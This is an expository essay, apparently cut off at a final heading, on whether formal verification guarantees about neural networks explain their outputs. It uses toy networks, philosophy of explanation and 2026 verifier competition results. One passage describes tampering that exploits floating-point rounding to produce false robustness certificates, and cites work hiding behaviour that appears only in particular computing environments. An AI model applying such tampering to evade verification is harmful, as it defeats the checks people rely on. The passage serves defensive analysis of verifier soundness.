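# What formal guarantees about neural networks explain about their outputs

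## What a guarantee states and what an explanation must do

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. It does this through a long series of simple operations on numbers, such as addition and multiplication. Training adjusts some of these numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples well enough. Once training stops, the parameters stay constant and the network computes one fixed mathematical function, which people can prove theorems about. A formal guarantee is a theorem about the network's behaviour, with its assumptions stated.

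Some researchers also offer these proofs as explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for instance, tries to explain why a network put an input into a particular class. It identifies a set of input features and proves that the class stays the same however the remaining features vary within a stated range. Whether such a proof explains the classification depends partly on what the theorem covers and partly on what one expects of an explanation.

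### Three forms of guarantee

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes a trained model's input-output behaviour as a function F: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. He distinguishes F from the model M that computes it, the optimisation procedure O that trained M, and the dataset D that O used. This distinction is useful because two networks with quite different parameters can compute the same F, so a theorem about F alone does not show how M computes it.

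A made-up network for loan decisions is small enough to show what a theorem about F can look like. It takes an applicant's income a and debt b, both in tens of thousands of euros, and computes the score

F(a, b) = max(0, a − b) − max(0, b − a − 5).

A score above 1 means approval, and any other score means refusal. Each "max" term is one unit of the network and is zero whenever the quantity inside it is negative. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2.5 scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and is refused.

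| Form of guarantee | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One network, every input in a region | The loan network refuses every applicant with an income between 2.8 and 3.2 and a debt between 2.25 and 2.75 | Applicants outside those ranges |
| One network, on average over a distribution | If incomes and debts fall independently and evenly between 0 and 4, the loan network approves an applicant with probability 9/32 | Which applicants it approves |
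| Every network of a class | No network that uses only additions, multiplications by constants and max(0, ·) outputs exactly the square of the income for every income between 0 and 4 | What any one of these networks does output |

All three statements have short proofs. In the top row's region, the score is highest when income is largest and debt is smallest, and that score is 3.2 − 2.25 = 0.95, below the approval threshold of 1. For the average, approval requires income to exceed debt by more than 1, and the pairs that meet this condition fill a triangle of area 4.5 in a square of area 16. The statement about the class holds because each permitted operation turns a graph made of straight pieces into another such graph, whereas the graph of the squaring function is curved everywhere.

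An input region is a set of inputs, usually infinite, over which someone states a guarantee. Testing cannot cover every input in an infinite region, so the guarantee needs a proof. Neural network verification is the field that supplies such proofs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes it as providing provable guarantees about a network's behaviour over a continuous input region. A region guarantee implies something about each input in the region, but an average guarantee does not. For example, a probability of 9/32 is compatible with either approval or refusal for a particular applicant. The accuracy figures that developers publish look like average guarantees, but they are measurements on a sample of test cases and have not been proved for the whole distribution. A necessity result is a theorem that every network in a class must have some feature, including networks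 that nobody has trained yet.

### Why-questions, and what they contrast

Räz's working definition of an explanation is an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that φ?". The fact φ is the explanandum, and whatever explains it is the explanans. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock's impact is the explanans. This explanans is a cause, but Räz also allows structural, statistical and mathematical explanations that cite no cause.

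The explanandum, the fact to be explained, has to be stated with care. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel, whose work set the terms for the modern philosophical debate, pointed out that a request to explain the aurora borealis has no clear meaning until someone restates it as a question about a particular fact, such as why the lights normally appear only at high northern latitudes or why they are brightest when sunspots are most numerous. The same is true of a request to explain a neural network. It could mean asking why the network refused a particular applicant or why it refuses everyone in that applicant's income bracket, which are different questions.

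Räz proposes to classify explanations by which part of machine learning does the explaining and which part is being explained. Explaining one output ŷ using the trained model M has the type M ⇒ ŷ. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to its label, are of this type. Explaining the whole function F using the model and its training O has the type {M, O} ⇒ F. Someone with no access to the model's internals can still feed in new data D′ and study the responses, which gives an explanation of the type {D′, F} ⇒ F.

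In this scheme, proving a guarantee about all inputs in a region from the network's parameters is a step from M to F, and it explains a pattern. Using that pattern to explain a single refusal is a second step, F ⇒ ŷ. Neither step includes the training procedure or the data, so neither can explain why training produced a network with this pattern.

Two people who ask about the same output may want different information. Räz illustrates this with the question why Adam ate the apple. If the stress is on "Adam", the answer might be that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", the answer might be that there was pie but Adam is watching his diet. The stress shows which alternative the asker has in mind, and that alternative determines which information is relevant. If the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2.5 asks "Why refusal and not approval?", the answer is that approval at this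 income requires a debt below 2. Räz also discusses a narrower request, for the inputs close to the actual one that would have changed the decision. A region guarantee is directly relevant to that request because it establishes that the region contains no such inputs.

Räz disputes the computer scientist Tim Miller's claim that all explanations involve a contrast. He argues that if the function F is simple enough, a description of it fully answers the open question of why someone got a given prediction, as far as the question concerns F. His more practical worry is that a contrast can exclude the answer that matters. A person who asks which change to her finances would have secured the loan already takes the network for granted, when perhaps the proper complaint is that the bank should have used another one. A guarantee about a single network has the same limitation, because it also takes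 that network for granted.

Philosophers also distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which show how it did. Räz's example is the universal approximation theorem. An early version establishes that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any margin of error, some network with S-shaped ("sigmoidal") units approximates the function to within that margin. Unlike the theorem in the table's bottom row, which covers every network, this one guarantees only that a suitable network exists. It explains how networks can, in principle, represent so many functions. Räz gives two reasons why it doesn't explain how an actual network came to represent its function. The construction in the proof does not correspond to the way people train networks, and early versions needed a number of parameters that grew exponentially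 with the size of the input.

The distinction also matters for claims about mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid but contradictory accounts of the same model's mechanism. Both accounts may describe ways to do the task, but at most one describes how the model does it.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

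If an explanation were just a proof of a certain form, every guarantee could plausibly count as one. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out the best-known theory of this kind, the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"). On this model, to explain a fact is to deduce a description of it from statements of particular conditions and general laws. The paper's opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The conditions include the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the glass warms and expands first, so the mercury sinks, and that the mercury then warms, expands more than the glass and rises.

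Hempel and Oppenheim impose four conditions on an explanation. The explanandum (the statement to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs. It must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it. Its statements must also be true. The requirement for laws excludes some valid arguments that explain nothing. For example, "the soap bubbles first expanded and then receded" implies that they first expanded, but, as Hempel remarks, it does not explain why they expanded.

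On this view, a law is more than a true generalisation because it also supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" supports the claim that this oxygen would have expanded had someone heated it. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" does not support the claim that another man would have been bald had he joined the board. A region guarantee does fairly well on this test, since the theorem supports the claim that the loan network would still have refused the applicant had the debt been 2.6 instead of 2.5. It is less clear that a fact about one bank's software counts as a law, and philosophers have no agreed definition of laws that would settle the question. A smaller difficulty is that an explanation must have empirical content, and a theorem about F is pure mathematics, so the testable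 premise has to be that the bank's computer runs F.

If we set these doubts aside, the following argument has the required form: the network refuses everyone in the region; this applicant is in the region; therefore the network refuses this applicant. A parallel from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, recounted in Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, suggests that this argument is not an explanation. Someone asks why a particular live oak keeps its leaves in winter and is told that all live oaks do. Bromberger held that this reply rejects the question instead of answering it. The questioner thought the tree was unusual and usefully learns that it is not, but still does not know why live oaks keep their leaves.

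The flagpole, also Bromberger's, is one of the two counterexamples that did most to persuade philosophers that deducing a fact from laws is not enough to explain it. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction seems to explain the length. But we can also use the same law and angle to deduce the pole's height from its shadow. If the sun is at 45 degrees and the shadow is ten metres long on level ground, the pole must be ten metres tall. This second deduction satisfies every condition of the deductive-nomological model, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

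In the loan network, we can also use the formula to work out from an income of 3 and a score of 0.5 that the debt was 2.5, or 25,000 euros. But the applicant's score is not the reason she owes that amount.

The other counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits to Henry Kyburg, concerns irrelevant premises. A person waves a wand over some table salt and casts a dissolving spell on it, and the salt then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, because all salt does, and from this generalisation about hexed salt one can deduce that the sample would dissolve. In Salmon's phrase, irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The deduction is valid, since adding a premise to a valid argument leaves it valid, but it doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because the spell made no difference.

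### Why running the network is not enough

Both objections bear on an explanation available for every output of every network, which is to deduce the output by doing the arithmetic on the input and the parameters. This is quite illuminating for the loan network, because anyone can see that 3 − 2.5 does not exceed 1, but few people would call it understanding for a network with billions of parameters. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observe that scientists may know all the parameters and still not understand the network's dynamics, because the interactions are too complex for anyone to match the activity of the units to recognisable features of the data. A human also could not follow all the steps from an input to an output in reasonable time.

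Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take the opposite view in *What is Interpretability?*. They argue that neural networks are already explainable and that special theories of explanation for them duplicate existing ones. According to Prasetya's summary in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, they survey four established accounts of explanation, including the deductive-nomological model, and find that complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation on any of them. A long deduction, for example, is still a deduction. On this view, people lack only an explanation that is easier to understand.

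Beisbart and Räz reply that computer scientists who try to make networks interpretable want to understand the model and its behaviour, and do not already have an explanation that merely needs simplifying. Räz adds that fitting the deductive-nomological model of explanation proves little, because bad explanations fit it too. This second reply seems stronger. Erasmus and colleagues are right that length alone does not disqualify an explanation, but the hexed salt argument is very short and still fails. A full trace of the arithmetic has the same fault, because it includes irrelevant steps. In the loan network, the second unit always outputs zero for incomes and debts between 0 and 4, so deleting it would not change any decision in that range. The trace still includes that unit and does not distinguish it from the unit on which the refusal depends. In a large network, the reader would face this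 problem in an enormous number of places.

Length does matter to understanding, however. Räz holds that an explanation must have some grounding in fact and be graspable, at least after suitable training, and that these two requirements are in tension. The complete history of an output is completely factual but too long for anyone to take in. Leaving things out makes it graspable, but also less true where the omission distorts.

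### Reasons to believe and reasons why

Some "why" questions ask for evidence rather than an explanation. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, "Why should that be so?" is usually a request for reasons to believe the forecast. Hempel called such questions reason-seeking, or epistemic, and distinguished them from explanation-seeking ones, which take the fact for granted and ask what accounts for it. He thought that a good explanation always gives grounds for belief as well. But evidence can fail to explain, as in Salmon's example of a barometer whose reading drops sharply before a storm. The drop is an excellent reason to expect the storm but no part of the explanation for it, because falling atmospheric pressure causes both.

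A proof is the best possible reason to believe its conclusion, so it is easy to think that a guarantee explains more than it does. Nobody needs a proof to believe an output they have already seen; the bank knows that its network refused the applicant. A region guarantee is useful for inputs that nobody has tried, where it can make a person certain of what the network will do. But that person may have checked every line of the proof and still not know what about the network makes the result true.

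People affected by automated decisions may want a justification more than a scientific explanation. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the "right to explanation" under European data protection law reflects this aim, since a rejected applicant wants to know the reasons that support the decision. Learning that the network would have refused all similar applicants doesn't give her such a reason, because a badly designed network can be perfectly consistent. Even a correct explanation doesn't amount to understanding by itself. Beisbart (2025) argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a person must also be committed to the explanation and able to use it.

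### What to ask of a guarantee

To judge whether a guarantee explains anything, one must first identify what the proof establishes, what it assumes, which inputs or networks it covers, and which why-question it answers, with which contrast. The region guarantee for the loan network proves that this one network refuses every applicant within the given ranges of income and debt, assuming the bank's computer runs the stated formula. It partly explains why a slightly smaller debt would not have helped the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2.5, since the network would still have refused that applicant at any debt down to 2.25. It does not explain why approval requires a margin of 1 between income and debt, which depends on how the bank built the network.

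## A certified output range for a small network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network for every input in a region. For the loan network, checking one corner of the region was enough. Larger networks need a general procedure, and two procedures can prove the same statement while revealing quite different amounts about the network. Another made-up network, again only an illustration, is small enough to show this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes

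h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = h1 + h2.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the standard name for the max(0, ·) operation in the loan network. A unit is active when the quantity inside its brackets is zero or more, and its output then equals that quantity. At the input (2, 1), h1 is 1, h2 is 3 and the output y is 4.

### The verification query

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), which uses the same two hidden units in a worked example, describes a verification problem as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The property holds if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, each specification instead describes a counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output is forbidden (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International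 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A verifier returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if it has proved that no such input exists, and "sat" if it has found one, which it must produce. It may also run out of time or stop without a result.

For the small network, suppose x1 ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and x2 from 0.5 to 1.5, and we forbid outputs below 2. The correct answer is "unsat", because no input in this range gives a forbidden output. If we forbid outputs below 4 instead, the correct answer is "sat", and the input (1.5, 1) is a counterexample because its output is 3. A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it can prove every true property it is given.

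### Two proofs of the same bound

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to answer such a query. It replaces each number in the calculation with a range and works through the network one operation at a time:

1. The quantity x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is at its lowest and x2 at its highest, which gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. It is largest at 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Its range is [0, 2].
2. The quantity x1 + x2 runs from 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Its range is [2, 4].
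3. ReLU changes neither range, because neither contains a negative number. So h1 lies in [0, 2] and h2 in [2, 4].
4. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts y in [2, 6].

No input in the region can produce an output outside this range, so the verifier can correctly return "unsat" for the query about outputs below 2.

The range is correct but too wide. Both units are active throughout the region, so we can drop the ReLUs and write y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 2·x1, which gives an exact range of [3, 5]. Interval propagation gives a wider range because it keeps only the range of each unit and ignores that the two units share their inputs. Its lower bound of 2 is the sum of the units' minima, 0 and 2, which occur at different inputs. The first unit reaches 0 only at (1.5, 1.5), where the second outputs 3, and the second reaches 2 only at (1.5, 0.5), where the first outputs 1. Gomes, Ribeiro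 and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give a similar example, in which one unit reaches its maximum of 1.2 only at an input where the other outputs 0.2. They call the method sound but incomplete.

The loss also makes x2 look relevant when it isn't. If we hold x1 at 2 and vary only x2, from 0.5 to 1.5, the output stays at 4, but interval propagation gives a range of [3, 5], as if x2 could move the output by 1 in either direction. If we instead restore the full range of x1 and widen the range of x2 to [0, 2], the lower bound from interval propagation falls to 1.5. It no longer proves that the output is at least 2, even though the true minimum is still 3.

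The interval proof gives a true reason for the bound: within the original region, the second unit contributes at least 2 by itself, and the first never contributes a negative amount. The algebraic proof shows that x2 cancels, so its lower limit doesn't matter, and also gives the actual output of 4 at (2, 1). A reader of the interval proof alone would naturally infer that the limit matters, since it is part of the sum 1.5 + 0.5 that produces the bound.

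Leading verifiers often recover cancellations of this kind. They bound each unit by linear expressions in the inputs instead of by a pair of numbers. If a unit is active throughout the region, its expression is exact, and adding the two expressions here gives 2·x1 immediately. A unit that is active for some inputs and not for others needs more care. In the widened region, x1 − x2 runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and h1 is at least α(x1 − x2) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Adding h2 gives

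y ≥ (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2.

With α = 0, the bound is 1.5, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, x2 drops out and the bound is 3, the true minimum. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes automatically.

How loose an interval bound is depends on how the network computes its function. A network with the single unit ReLU(2·x1) has the same output as ours everywhere in the original region, and interval propagation gives exactly [3, 5] for it. One set of queries in the 2026 competition uses Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one for which the same property is harder to prove. This matters when reading an explanation off a proof, because some of what the proof contains may reflect how the network happens to be written, or the method of proof.

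### Three facts to explain

It is easy to run together three facts about this network:

- the output at (2, 1) is 4;
- the output at (2, 1) is at least 2;
- the output is at least 2 at every input in the region.

The certified range [2, 6] cannot explain why the output at (2, 1) is 4, because an output of 3 would also fall within it. The same is true even of the exact range [3, 5]. The formula y = 2·x1 does explain the output, given that x1 is 2. It also explains the lower bound for the whole region, because x1 is never below 1.5 there.

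The bound for the region implies the bound at the single input, but it is harder to say whether it also explains it. There is some reason to think it does. Someone who has only run the network at (2, 1) doesn't know whether the output was at least 2 only because x2 was exactly 1. The theorem rules that out by identifying a set of changes to the input that would have kept the output at least 2. But it doesn't identify any change that would have brought the output below 2. The inference from every input in the region to this one also has the same form as Bromberger's reply about the live oak, which keeps its leaves because all live oaks do.

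### Woodward's test

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), helps make both sides more precise. Woodward holds that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The relevant differences are interventions, which change a variable in a way that can affect the outcome only through that variable, as when someone types a different number into one input field and leaves the rest alone. An explanation of an outcome's value must cite a generalisation that relates the outcome to another variable and correctly describes how at least one intervention on that variable would have changed the outcome.

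The bound for the region does quite well on the first part of this, because we can use it to answer infinitely many questions of the right kind. For example, the output would still have been at least 2 if x2 had been 0.7, or if x1 had been 1.6 and x2 had been 1.4. The bound also holds under intervention, unlike the generalisation about the bald school board.

It fails the second part. If we treat "Is the output at least 2?" as a variable with the values yes and no, every change that the theorem covers leaves the answer at yes. Only inputs outside the region can change the answer to no, and the theorem does not cover them. Leaving the region does not by itself change the answer, because whoever wrote the query chose the boundary, and the network need not behave differently beyond it. The points (3, 1) and (0.5, 1) are both outside the region, but the output is 6 at the first and 1.5 at the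 second.

The input x1 makes the difference. With x2 at 1, the output falls below 2 exactly when x1 falls below 1. If x1 is 2, no value of x2 brings the output below 4, which matters for the sufficient feature sets in the next section.

Suppose x2 still ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, but x1 now ranges from 0 to 0.4. Then x1 − x2 is always negative, so h1 is 0, and x1 + x2 is at most 1.9. Interval propagation therefore proves the output stays below 2. Together with the first guarantee, this one covers an intervention that changes the answer, lowering x1 from 2 to 0.4 with x2 at 1. The pair meets Woodward's requirement, although it does not locate the threshold. Woodward prefers explanations that cover a wider range of what-if questions, so the formula y = 2·x1 is better still by his standards. It gives the output itself whenever both units are active.

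A failed proof can also be useful. When a verifier returns "sat", it supplies an input that produces a forbidden output, and comparing that input with the actual one may show which differences mattered to the output.

Information about what is irrelevant often improves an explanation, so one could object that Woodward asks too much. But someone who learns only that the spell made no difference to the hexed salt still does not know why the salt dissolved. A reader who has only the bound for the region is in a similar position. They know whether a slightly different input would have pushed the output below 2, but not much about why the output was at least 2.

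### What verifiers can certify

The network above has two hidden units. Whether any of this applies to networks people use depends on what verifiers can handle, and that has changed considerably since Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Each ReLU that may or may not be active doubles the number of cases, so n such units could require 2ⁿ cases. Reluplex delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as it can. No such strategy removes the difficulty entirely, because verification queries can encode arbitrary logic puzzles. One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes random logical formulas as networks with one hidden layer.

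Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 units, five inputs for the aircraft's positions and movements, and five outputs, one per advisory. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in the competition, with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

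The best current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound. If the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a particular unit being active or inactive, and bounds each case separately. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN in the main track of the 2026 competition.

| Query set | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
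|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained to be certifiable | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Whole main track | – | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

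A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The VGG-16 queries concern by far the largest network in the table, but some of them let only a single pixel vary. The last set of networks is hard because it deliberately includes many queries that α,β-CROWN had taken a long time on or had not finished in an earlier run of 60,000. One of these networks correctly labels 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the earlier run, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct under every change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value for 66.0% of the images, and timed out on 6.6%.

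The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 sets of queries in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets. The 2026 runner-up was Vibecheck, a verifier that an AI coding assistant wrote for its developers over two months. It settled 3,108 main-track queries, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

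Verifiers do make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Such errors can be hard to catch. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while no other tool claimed more than 123. The scoring counted all 200 as correct because nobody produced a counterexample. But the set's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may well be right about these networks, but the competition result is weak evidence either way.

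A verifier's answer also contains less information than the proofs discussed above. The competition requires a counterexample with every "sat" but does not yet require a proof with every "unsat", though the organisers describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. A user who receives only "unsat" learns that the property holds, if the verifier is sound, but cannot tell whether some input cancelled out in the calculation.

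### The proved function and the running program

Woodward's interventions are changes to things in the world, and one cannot intervene on a formula, so the interventions in this section have to be changes to the inputs of a running program. That program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Most verifiers use exact real numbers in their proofs, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after each operation.

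A small change to the example shows that rounding can put the output outside the proven range. Let the output be y = (h1 + h2 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the added terms cancel, and interval propagation still proves that the output lies in [2, 6]. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring representable numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. At (2, 1), the sum 100,000,004 rounds to 100,000,000, and the program outputs 0. A program that subtracted one large constant from the other before adding h1 and h2 would output 4.

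This network is contrived, but the problem also arises in practice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs at which rounding falsified the claims of two verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a more cautious kind of certifier would avoid the problem. This kind calculates a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes, and certifies an image only if the winning label's lead is larger than any permitted change to the image could remove. The limit is usually an overestimate, so there was some hope that the extra margin would absorb rounding errors. Murray chose a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has been formally proved correct.

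For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes to the image with a total size of at most about two millionths, which is far too small to matter. A search through ordinary images found none at the sizes that people normally certify. Murray then altered the network for handwritten digits similarly to the example above, by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the running program labelled differently. The same alteration to a network for colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. These counts are minimums, since the search could have missed some.

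This evidence suggests that rounding is a minor concern for honestly trained networks but a serious one when somebody has a motive to tamper with the parameters. Murray recounts that Attila Szász and colleagues, in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), hid behaviour in networks that appears only in particular computing environments, for example when the hardware adds numbers in a certain order. A proof about the exact function cannot detect this, because exact sums do not depend on the order of addition.

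Several methods can narrow the gap, each with drawbacks. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires that much extra lead before certifying. This lowers the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified from 95.40% to 95.17% for the digit network, and from 35.95% to 16.96% for the colour photographs, although additional measurements before deployment bring the second figure back up to 27.52%. The method assumes standard rounding rules and does not cover hardware that combines or reorders operations, so it does not resolve the problem that Szász and colleagues raised.

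Another approach is to verify the program's code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, the tool ESBMC settled 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC's highest count of correct answers was 375, in a configuration that also gave 69 wrong answers. *TorchLean* (2026) instead defines 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so that theorems about a network can take rounding into account.

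For now, most of the tools in the competition, including α,β-CROWN, prove statements about exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that a different environment could give a different result in borderline cases.

The gap affects explanation as well as safety. On Hempel and Oppenheim's model, the premises of an explanation must be true, and "this computer runs the function F" is usually not quite true. A more defensible premise is that the program's output stays within some small distance δ of F throughout the region. The explanation then depends on tightness, the closeness of a proved bound to the true value. The interval proof shows that the small network's exact output is at least 2, which doesn't rule out that even a tiny rounding error could take the program's output below 2. The algebraic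 proof shows that the exact output is at least 3, so the program's output is at least 2 for any δ up to 1.

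## Input features proved sufficient for a decision

The certified range for the two-unit network covers many changes that would have kept its output at 2 or more, but it identifies none that would have taken the output below 2. Some researchers in formal verification use a similar guarantee to explain a decision. They hold some features of an input at their actual values and prove that the network's decision cannot change however the others vary. They then offer the fixed features as the explanation.

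Gomes and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that diagnoses flu in a 40-year-old, 70-kilogram patient who is sneezing and has a headache. If the network diagnoses flu in every patient with those two symptoms, whatever their weight and age, the symptoms explain the diagnosis.

### Sufficient and minimal sets

Let x be the actual input, f(x) the network's decision, R the input region and S a set of features. S is a sufficient feature set if

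f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in R that has the same values as x on all the features in S.

In most recent work, R contains every input whose features are all within a distance ε of their actual values, and ε is the radius of the region. Gomes and colleagues instead let the free features take any value in their full range.

The set of all features is always sufficient, which makes it useless as an explanation. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, meaning a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any one feature. In the hexed salt example, being hexed, being salt and being in water are together sufficient for dissolving, but a minimal set leaves out being hexed because being salt and being in water are sufficient by themselves.

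In *Towards Formal XAI* (explainable AI), Bassan and Katz (2022) argue for proving which input features "by themselves already determine the classification". Most existing tools look for these features heuristically, for instance by trying a sample of altered inputs, so they can miss an input that changes the decision. A proof rules this out. Bassan and Katz warn that heuristic results may be skewed and may not satisfy the guidelines of bodies such as the European Union and the OECD. They also prefer small sets of features, which they consider more informative.

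Evidence supports the worry about heuristics. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* compares proved sets with those from two well-known heuristic tools, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three collections. Anchors produced a sufficient set for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and SIS did so for 22%, 6% and 0%. Anchors took about a second or less per image. The test is demanding, because a single counterexample anywhere in the region counts as a failure and the tools are designed to find only nearly sufficient sets. The comparison shows that sampling does not guarantee sufficiency, but a set that failed may still fix the decision across almost all of the region.

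### Freeing one feature at a time

Given a verifier that always reaches an answer, a simple search finds a minimal set:

1. Start with S containing every feature.
2. Choose a feature in S and ask the verifier whether the decision can change when this feature varies along with all those already freed.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, free the feature by removing it from S. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep the feature.
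4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

The search needs one pass over the features. Freeing more features only adds inputs that the proof must cover, so the search never needs to recheck a feature it had to keep. An image of 28 by 28 pixels therefore needs 784 queries, one per pixel.

Suppose the two-unit network's output counts as "medium" from 3.5 to 4.5, "low" below that and "high" above it. At the input (2, 1) the output is 4, so the decision is "medium". Let x1 range from 1.5 to 2.5 and x2 from 0.5 to 1.5, as before. If we let x2 vary and hold x1 at 2, the output stays at 4, so we can drop x2. If we then let x1 vary too, the input (1.5, 1) gives an output of 3 and the decision "low", so we have to keep x1. The minimal set is {x1}.

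This explains more than the certified range did, because the search found the kind of change Woodward asks for, lowering x1 to 1.5. But anyone who receives only the set {x1} doesn't see this counterexample or learn that "medium" requires x1 to be between 1.75 and 2.25.

### The choice of region and verifier

The same search can return a different set for the same decision.

| Range of x2 | Verifier | Output with x1 held at 2 | Set returned |
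|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Exact | Exactly 4 | {x1} |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Interval bounds | Somewhere in [3, 5] | {x1, x2} |
| 0 to 3 | Exact | From 4 to 5 | {x1, x2} |

Interval bounds put the output between 3 and 5 whichever of the two features we free, so a search that uses these bounds keeps both features. The set {x1, x2} is still sufficient, because a sound verifier never frees a feature wrongly, but it is no longer minimal. It includes x2 only because the verifier missed a cancellation.

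Widening the range of x2 adds it to the set for a better reason, because x2 can then change the decision. Once x2 exceeds 2, the first unit outputs zero and the total is 2 + x2. When x2 is 3, the total reaches 5 and the decision becomes "high".

A region can specify which alternatives the asker has in mind, so dependence on the region is not necessarily a fault. The problem is that the researcher usually picks the region, often for technical reasons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses a radius of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs because that value is common in verification benchmarks, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network is not very robust.

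These choices have a large effect. In one experiment on the digit network, the average set grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. The smallest radius, 0.001, is less than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. No other image that such a file could store lies within that radius. The CIFAR-10 explanations may be correct, but their relevance is open to question because they concern differences that would disappear if someone saved the image.

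If no change within the radius can alter the decision, the minimal set is empty. This would happen in the two-unit network if "medium" covered every output from 3 to 5. An empty set is reassuring to someone worried about small disturbances, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which part of an image made the network classify it as a 7. So at a given radius, these explanations tend to include fewer features for more robust networks.

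### Searching larger networks

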